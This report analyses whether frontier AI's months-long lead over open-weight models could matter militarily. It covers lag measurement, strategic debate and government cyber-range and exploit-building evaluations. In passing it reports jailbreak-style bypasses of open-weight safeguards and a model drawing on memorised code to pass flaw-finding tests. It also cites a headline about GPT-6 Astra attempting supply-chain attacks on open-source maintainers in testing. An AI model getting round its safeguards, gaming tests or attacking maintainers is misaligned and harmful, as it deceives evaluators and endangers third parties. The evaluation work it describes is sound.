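# National security tasks where only frontier AI may confer military value

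## What frontier and open-weight models are, and how the gap is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Today's frontier models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code and can write software, operate a computer and work through long tasks with little supervision. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the leading ones and keep them closed, so customers can send requests to a model on the company's servers but cannot download it. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run privately and modify, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

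The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve a defence ministry, monitor its use, or end its service, but nobody can recall open weights that the ministry has already copied to its own machines. Built-in refusals don't restrict the ministry for long either. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that whoever hosts an open-weight model can get round its safeguards. A state without access to frontier models therefore still has a capable model, some months behind the best, for any military or intelligence use it likes. The value of frontier access in a conflict is the value of that remaining lead.

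The public frontier, meaning the best models that customers can use, lags behind the internal frontier, the finished or nearly finished models that developers have not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. It also assumes that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. Almost all published comparisons omit this interval between training and release because they use release dates, which outsiders can see.

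### Turning test scores into months

Analysts usually measure the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. They run all the models on the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open model, and subtract its release date from the open model's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a recent example, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model at that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag quoted at release is therefore the lowest figure available,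 and a state that depends on open weights is further behind than that most of the time.

The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by averaging the gap over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average gap rose to six months.

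CAISI pools its tests in another way, borrowing a method that psychologists use to grade exams. Each model *i* gets one ability number, θᵢ, and each task *j* one difficulty number, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), then equal e raised to the power (θᵢ − δⱼ). Dividing one model's odds on a task by another's cancels the task's difficulty, δⱼ, and leaves only the difference in the models' abilities, θ. CAISI sets the scale so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and a lead of *d* points therefore multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400).

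Odds are not probabilities, and the two are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which is impossible for any task that the weaker model already solves more than one time in ten. What 400 points buy depends on the starting point:

| Weaker model's success rate | Success rate with 400 more points |
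|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

A planner would care most about the middle rows, where a tool goes from usually failing to succeeding about half the time, or from succeeding about half the time to being reliable.

On this scale, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI's previous major test of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 in April, found a lag of about eight months.

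Another estimate of GLM-5.2's lag is barely half as long. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied the same subtraction to a different Artificial Analysis index and matched the model with GPT-5.4, released only 3.4 months earlier. The choice of test matters a great deal, because developers can train towards a public benchmark much more easily than towards one they have never seen. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4, which looked roughly level with American models on the benchmarks its developer had chosen to report but fell behind on several others that CAISI had committed to in advance. Military work is closer to the private case, since no developer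 tunes a model on a ministry's classified problems, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide.

### What a lag in months leaves out

The same lag in months can represent a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster. In Raschka's figures for 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months and 31 points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about three months but only 14 points ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo. Similarly, Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took more than eight months to cover.

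A single pooled score also assumes that a lead helps equally on every kind of task. CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 show how far from true that can be:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford contest mathematics | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Repairing real software projects | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (private test) | 41.7% | 80.1% |

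On the first two rows, both models score near the maximum and the gap is within the margin of error. On the last row, the closed model passed nearly twice as many of the hidden checks as the open one. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's running list of results, *Open-weight models*, shows open models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of half-built furniture, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a similar lag for hacking skills.

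Reliability is harder to see in a score. If a job has twenty steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of such jobs, while one at 95% finishes about 36%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true gap is likely smaller. Cloutier and colleagues give a hint of this from practice. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of tests, but they kept using Fable for daily work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work.

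Lower prices can partly offset a gap in capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Spending on inference, the computing used each time a model runs, can buy more attempts or longer reasoning, so a force with a model at half the price can try the same problem twice for the same money. This works well where a machine can check the answer, such as by testing whether a program runs. It helps much less with a campaign plan, where picking the good attempt out of ten may be as hard as writing it. Models that are free to download also still cost money to run. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, and Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning about three trillion parameters. The lag figures therefore apply only to states that have substantial computing hardware.

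The closed American models that CAISI tested also differ from the ones ordinary customers get. CAISI switched off their outer safeguards to measure the most they could do, and only a government with a special arrangement gets that version. For a task the safeguards block, a frontier subscription may be less useful than an older open-weight model that a user has stripped of its refusals.

Finally, the lag is measured from a model's release, but armies need time to put software into service. The fielding time is the time from a model becoming available to a force using it in real missions. If it exceeds the lag, the rival may have an equal model before the first side has used its own. Military value depends on the period of exclusive use, during which one side can use a capability in operations and its rival cannot. Even a short period can be enough if it produces a lasting gain, one that survives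 after the rival catches up, such as a broken cipher.

### Has the gap narrowed, and why is it so small?

The gap seems to have narrowed somewhat during 2026. On Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published in July after K3 topped a ranking of front-end coding, overstated the change in its title.

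Over a longer period the trend is much less clear. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 is slightly longer than the three months it found for 2023 to 2025. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. The gap seems to open with each new technique and close as others copy it, rather than shrink steadily.

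The reason the gap closes so quickly is disputed. One proposed explanation is post-training, in which developers take a model that has already learned from general text, have it attempt many tasks, and reinforce what works. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes Z.ai as saying it changed only the post-training between GLM-5.2 and its much stronger successor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* similarly describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more computing power used for post-training, across hundreds of subject areas. A developer can do this in months without building a model from scratch. Interconnects adds that Chinese companies may be buying many of the same training tasks that American companies use.

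The other answer is distillation, training one model on another's outputs. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, by the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), accuses six Chinese firms, including Moonshot and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models through proxies and resold accounts. The agencies call this the core of the firms' strategy. Interconnects argues that it is a minor factor, because copying answers does not give a company the training tasks or the machinery to run them at scale. Neither side has published a measurement of how much of any model's ability came from distillation. The amount affects how long the gap will last, because a developer can't distil a model it can't query. An American company that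 withheld its best model would slow the followers down if the agencies are right, but would make little difference if Interconnects is right.

Interconnects considers release timing the largest cause of the small public gap. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, open-weight models are considerably further behind the frontier labs' internal models than behind their public ones. Amazon Ergo, for instance, was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 by release dates. Including the 114-day delay that Cloutier and colleagues assume for Mythos would make the gap more than nine months. A government that gets models before the public does would have that longer lead.

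### The models and the tasks

Most of the evidence on military uses involves a few models. The release dates below come mainly from Epoch AI, CAISI and SemiAnalysis, and the date for Mythos Preview comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model | Developer | Access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 5 February 2026 |
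| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 16 July 2026; weights planned for 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 14 August 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 23 October 2026; weights 4 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | November 2026 |

The newest leading open-weight model is not necessarily the best for every purpose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. An older model may therefore serve an attacker better.

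Five kinds of work are the likeliest places for the remaining gap to matter:

- Attack and defence in cyberspace means finding flaws in software, turning them into break-ins, and closing them before an enemy gets there.
- Long operational planning means building a campaign plan out of many dependent steps and revising it as events upset it.
- Weapons research and codebreaking reward a single discovery that nobody else has yet made.
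- Strategic analysis means forecasting events and judging an adversary's intentions from incomplete intelligence.
- Countering an adversary's AI means detecting, deceiving or disabling the models that the other side runs.

The relevant tasks are those where a frontier model would succeed, the best open-weight model would fail, and the difference would change a military outcome. A higher score for the frontier model is weak evidence of this, because it nearly always scores higher.

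## Arguments over whether a lead of months can decide a conflict

Discussions of AI and national security often start from a comparison with nuclear weapons, in which one country gets a decisive weapon first and its rivals have no answer until they build their own. Mitre (2025) presented a version of this worry from the research organisation RAND to the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The five problems concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. The first is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyberattack so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that the victim can't hit back in cyberspace. The other four are a general shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI, help for non-experts who want to build dangerous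 weapons, AI systems that act outside human control, and the instability that the race itself could create.

### The case that a small lead is enough

Mitre's example is narrower than the phrase "wonder weapon" suggests, because a country that can no longer retaliate in cyberspace still has its missiles, possibly including nuclear ones. James Fearon, a political scientist, considers the harder problem of preventing nuclear retaliation in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), using "AGI" loosely enough to include today's frontier models. An attacker would have to disable every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead, or the systems that command them. That takes thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If a plan has a thousand independent steps and each works 99.9% of the time, all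 of them work only about 37% of the time.

Fearon adds that a cyberattack on command systems would do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the victim's government. The victim can also prepare without advanced AI, by disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks, adding decoys or hiding more weapons. Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to let one nuclear power conquer another. The outcome of a fight between nuclear powers depends heavily on which side will run the greater risk, and having a better model does little to change which side that is.

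Fearon is less dismissive about limited wars. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first force to exploit AI-driven targeting might likewise seize territory that its opponent won't risk nuclear war over. A force that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command and surveillance might also gain a large advantage, "at least in the short run". Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic. If a lead of months can decide anything, it is much more likely to do so in the opening weeks of a limited war than in a nuclear exchange.

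*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, makes a broader case based on thresholds. If AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, a country slightly behind loses little. If ability jumps at some threshold of spending, a small lead can put one country past it while its rival is still below. A third possibility is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. The paper also notes that frontier models have tended to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the first country past one threshold will probably be the first past many.

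In their main example, AI is making undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would then bring a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first deployed, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what the navy could have expected at the end of that boat's life. Missile submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find, so such an advance could undermine deterrence.

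The same arithmetic shows why a lead of months might matter, although the illustration doesn't include one. If research moved at ten times its normal speed, a rival six months behind would be missing five years of ordinary progress, but the tenfold figure is a supposition. Pruet and colleagues report that AI shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make submarine detectors more practical, but they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. A navy would also have to build the detectors and spread them across an ocean, which faster research would speed up much less. Fearon relays a suggestion that nuclear powers could also move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's submarine hunters can't follow.

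A threshold could also start a war that the leader is not sure to win. In Pruet and colleagues' simple two-country scenario, the trailing country has little reason to attack if AI improves gradually, but a stronger reason to strike early if it expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage abruptly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see serious danger in a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage, even if that expectation is wrong.

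Anthropic says in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they close loopholes in chip export controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. In the first of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. The 12 to 24 months is a policy goal, and Anthropic describes the current lead only as "at least several months". Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these policies would hold back.

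The argument that such a lead has military value also depends on the claim that a government can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Anthropic mentions Chinese military purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, but gives no figures for how long any force took to turn a new model into a working system. In its second scenario, the balance of power shifts towards China even though Chinese models are still slightly weaker than American ones, because China's government and economy adopt AI faster.

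### The case that adoption and copying cancel it

For their paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed 18 security officials, former officials and researchers, and adoption often came up as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared the problem to serving a "bounteous feast" to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complains that the Defense Department has had its wake-up call and now needs "to get out of bed". Discussing the second of RAND's problems in testimony, Mitre similarly concedes that the ability to adopt a technology has historically mattered more than being first to invent it.

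The interviewees didn't all emphasize the same thing. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought the most important thing was to get there first, so as to turn AI into real advances as fast as possible. None of the 18 felt confident predicting how AI would change international security. Their remarks are good evidence about American institutions, which most of them know from the inside, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a rival would move.

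Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a general theory behind the adoption argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would shorten any lead based on access alone.

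The essay is about society in general, and it applies to some military work much better than to the rest. A new planning system has to fit the habits of thousands of officers, the software they already use and how their commanders make decisions. A small cyber unit may need little more than the model, some computers and a list of targets. Anthropic's "weeks" is therefore believable for the cyber unit but very hard to believe for the planning system. Kapoor and colleagues also hold that reform can speed up slow institutions, so a force that takes years today may not always take that long.

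In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin describes AI development as a continuous process with no finish line, in which competitors can and will copy each advance. Graylin puts the American lead over China at two to three months, shorter than most of the measured open-weight lags. Graylin adds that soon after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it at hacking and was available to ordinary customers. That example shows how briefly one American company stays ahead of another, but not that an open-weight model had caught up with either.

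Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A temporary lead can still decide a conflict that happens while it lasts. Graylin cites the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years, but the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test. A monopoly of a few months would have been long enough for that. But the monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. What the United States could do with its lead depended at least as much on the conflict as on how long the lead lasted.

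Copying doesn't always close a gap either. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), simulations of a leading and a following economy produced two patterns under a wide range of assumptions. Either technology spreads and the early lead fades, or feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead grows until it is overwhelming. A country that uses AI more collects more data for improving it and earns more money to spend on computing, so the feedback doesn't require AI that improves itself. The simulations cover economies rather than wars, and they can't show which pattern the real world is following. Open-weight models have stayed a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier, which gives little sign of a runaway lead but doesn't rule out a growing gap in ability.

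### A simple model of exclusive use

Both sides of this debate talk about "the lead" as if it were one number, when at least three matter. Start the clock on the day the leader's armed forces can first obtain a new model. They begin using it in operations after their own fielding time. The rival obtains an equal model only after the capability lag has passed, and then needs its own fielding time. The interval between the two starts is the period of exclusive use:

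$$\text{exclusive use} = \text{capability lag} + \text{rival's fielding time} - \text{own fielding time}$$

The table works this out in months. The rival's fielding times are assumptions.

| Case | Capability lag | Own fielding time | Rival's fielding time (assumed) | Exclusive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces are quick | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The leader is slow and the rival is faster | 6 | 18 | 6 | −6 |
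| Both forces are slow | 6 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| The same slow leader, with Anthropic's shortest lead | 12 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| The same slow leader, with Anthropic's longest lead | 24 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Eighteen months is a plausible figure for a slow leader, since Graylin reports that security certification alone can take the American military more than 12 months. Graylin says only that Chinese government agencies face far fewer testing delays, which is not enough to estimate a figure for China.

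A result of minus six months means that the rival's forces use this level of AI six months before the leader's forces do, even though the leader's companies built it first. This happens with every new generation of models, so the leader's forces are always using AI that is 18 months behind the frontier, while the rival's are using AI that is 12 months behind. Six of the rival's 12 months come from its capability lag and six from fielding.

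Slow adoption cancels a lead in AI only if the leader is slower to adopt than its rival by at least the length of the lead. If both forces take the same number of years, a force with a lead of three to six months still fields the technology three to six months earlier. An article in The Cipher Brief makes a common mistake when it calls such a lead effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Long fielding times do make the result hard to predict. If either programme could easily run a year late, a planner can infer very little from a six-month lead about who will be first.

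The lag in the formula can differ from the open-weight lag. Government access before public release would lengthen it, by nearly four months if the delay is what Cloutier and colleagues assume for Mythos. A rival with its own AI companies may have better models than the ones it can download. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief, says that China operates models that outsiders can't see, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. The open-weight lag best fits a state with no frontier developer of its own.

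The formula also leaves out how much AI each side can run. A rival with an equal model but far fewer chips can watch fewer networks and work on fewer problems at once. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips the Chinese company Huawei produces in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's. That overstates China's disadvantage, because Chinese companies also smuggle in American chips and rent them in foreign data centres. Even so, the leader may still be able to run more AI after a rival has matched its model.

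In another respect, the formula overstates the leader's advantage. The rival often doesn't need an equal model to blunt a new capability. It can disconnect a network, change its codes or move its forces, and it may learn what to do from the first visible use of the capability. Where an easy countermeasure exists, the useful period ends when the rival adopts it, which could be days after the first attack. The leader therefore has a reason to save a capability for an important moment, but the longer it waits, the less of the period remains.

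### Tasks that could repay a short period

For much military work, a few months of exclusive use of frontier AI bring very little advantage. For example, a force that summarises reports slightly better than its rival for six months gains only a small, temporary benefit. Three conditions could make a short lead much more valuable, and the evidence in the rest of the report is assessed against them.

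One way a lead of months could decide a conflict is by producing a gain that lasts after the rival catches up. Pruet and colleagues mention "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a spy agency stores encrypted messages that it can't yet read. If a frontier model found a way to break the cipher, the agency could read years of stored messages within weeks, and the rival couldn't make them secret again by catching up. A country can also keep a discovery to itself long after rivals match the model that made it. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before outside researchers published the idea. Defenders can make lasting gains too, because a software flaw they repair stays repaired, although a later model may find others.

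An AI lead can disappear in the time it takes to build and deploy what the AI designs. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, production processes and units trained to use the weapon. If that takes five years, a rival six months behind in AI may come up with an equivalent design long before the leader has deployed anything. Far less has to be built to exploit a broken cipher, so it is more likely than a new aircraft to give a lasting advantage.

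Another condition is that the task must require a frontier model. This is true only where an older model has practically no chance of success however often it tries, or where the user can't risk failures, as when an intruder who triggers an alarm may not get a second attempt. If an older model succeeds occasionally, a state can pay for more attempts, provided it can recognise the one that works. At a 2% chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 64% of the time.

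Pruet and colleagues suggest that military planning could contain thresholds of this kind. They describe "trap" structures, in which a move looks attractive at first but turns out badly several decisions later, with the reorganisation of supply lines as a classic example. A planner who can reliably see eight decisions ahead could set a trap that takes effect at the seventh, and an opponent who sees only five would fall into it. A small difference in foresight could therefore matter a great deal if only one side can see far enough ahead to detect the trap. This argument relies only on an analogy with games, and the paper does not measure how deep real military traps are. It also assumes that more computing power can increase foresight, so the weaker side might be able to cross the threshold by adding computing power.

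The remaining condition is an opponent who adapts. In a fixed task such as translating intercepted messages, a better model adds little once the current one is good enough. In a contest, how good a model has to be depends on the opponent's model. A defender whose AI catches every intruder using last spring's AI may still miss one using this autumn's. Small advantages also add up over repeated encounters. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds. Real engagements aren't independent, and the loser of the first few may not be able to continue, which could make an early advantage worth even more.

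But an opponent who adapts can also change the contest so that intelligence matters less. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. No model, however capable, can predict the choice before the order goes out. Air-gapping similarly reduces the advantage of intelligence in cyberspace, though it makes the defender's own systems harder to use. A frontier model is therefore most valuable where the opponent has to keep responding to it and has no simple physical way to avoid the contest.

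None of the three conditions is enough by itself. A lasting gain doesn't depend on frontier access if last year's open-weight model could have produced it, and a capability that only the frontier model has may still be useless if the rival can neutralise it within hours. The best candidates are tasks that an older model can't do, or can't do against a capable opponent, and whose results the rival can't undo by catching up. For other tasks, the leader needs the fight to happen while it alone has the capability. An attacker can sometimes arrange that timing, but a defender usually can't.

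## Simulated cyberattacks comparing frontier and open-weight models

Government institutes and security firms have tested frontier and open-weight models on the same targets, so cyberattack is the military use of AI with the most direct comparisons between them. Some tests are benchmarks, which are collections of separate problems such as finding the flaw in one program. Others are cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

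### Short tasks and a small network

The broadest comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web security and cryptography, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and eight usually need a specialist with more than ten years in the field. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

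In its own tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 equaled Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. CAISI rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same network for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

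| Model | Access | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full solves in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| Best American models, July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On that basis, AISI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

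Kimi K3 barely passed Opus 4.6 and fell well short of Mythos Preview, and by July the best American models were more than eleven steps ahead of it. Comparing release dates still puts Kimi K3 only about three months behind, since Mythos Preview, the first closed model to average at least 17 steps, came out about three months earlier. That lag looks short mainly because frontier performance jumped sharply in April.

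The open-weight models were cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a full-length run on the range costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the cheapest but not the best value, since it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

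### Building exploits

An exploit is code or a procedure that turns a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests how well a model can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The tester tells the model about each flaw, and the model earns credit for each milestone towards arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

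In an evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. All of Kimi K3's credit came from the earlier milestones. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20. In July, only frontier models appeared able to produce complete exploits of this kind.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model and concludes that it can build complete exploits without human help. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. On another 100 tasks, which used open-source software, GLM-5.3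 took full control of the program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did.

An open-weight model therefore took four to five months to match the model Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Anthropic has little commercial reason to report that a free rival matches its restricted product, although the finding supports its case for tighter controls on Chinese developers.

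The frontier had moved on in the meantime. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

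GLM-5.3 was as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. In the additional four hours, it completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, which widened the gap. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because that is the maximum score, the benchmark can't measure the model's full lead.

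The tie at finding flaws may also overstate GLM-5.3's usefulness against unfamiliar software. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and examined how GLM-5.3 found them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on a version of the code it remembered from training. Memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported what it had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily favour GLM-5.3 over its rivals. But no model is likely to remember the private code of an enemy's air-defence system, so a tie on public code is weak evidence of a tie on private code.

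These results fit with the six to seven months that Barry reported for Epoch AI. Fasano and colleagues also quote CAISI's 17 September assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It may still be, since Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Most of the closed models in the government tests ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

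### Carrying an attack through

Irregular has also tested whether models can complete longer attacks. Its CyScenarioBench draws on real incidents and requires a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular saw closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

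Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for two closed OpenAI models, 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3's result instead counts the scenarios it completed at least once, which is a more lenient measure. Even if GLM-5.3 had completed its three scenarios on every attempt, its average over all 13 would have been 23%. Assuming that Irregular used the same scenarios throughout, GLM-5.3 was therefore behind GPT-5.6 Sol and at less than half of GPT-6 Astra's rate.

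The consulting firm Booz Allen found open-weight models closer to the top in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks 18 American and Chinese models on a "Cyber Weapon Index". Half of the index measures how well a model finds flaws in finished programs without seeing their source code. The other half measures how far it gets through seven stages of an attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control. Booz Allen judged this progress from the network's logs, so a model got no credit for successes it merely reported. Claude Mythos came first with an index of 80, scoring 74 on the first half and 86 on the second.

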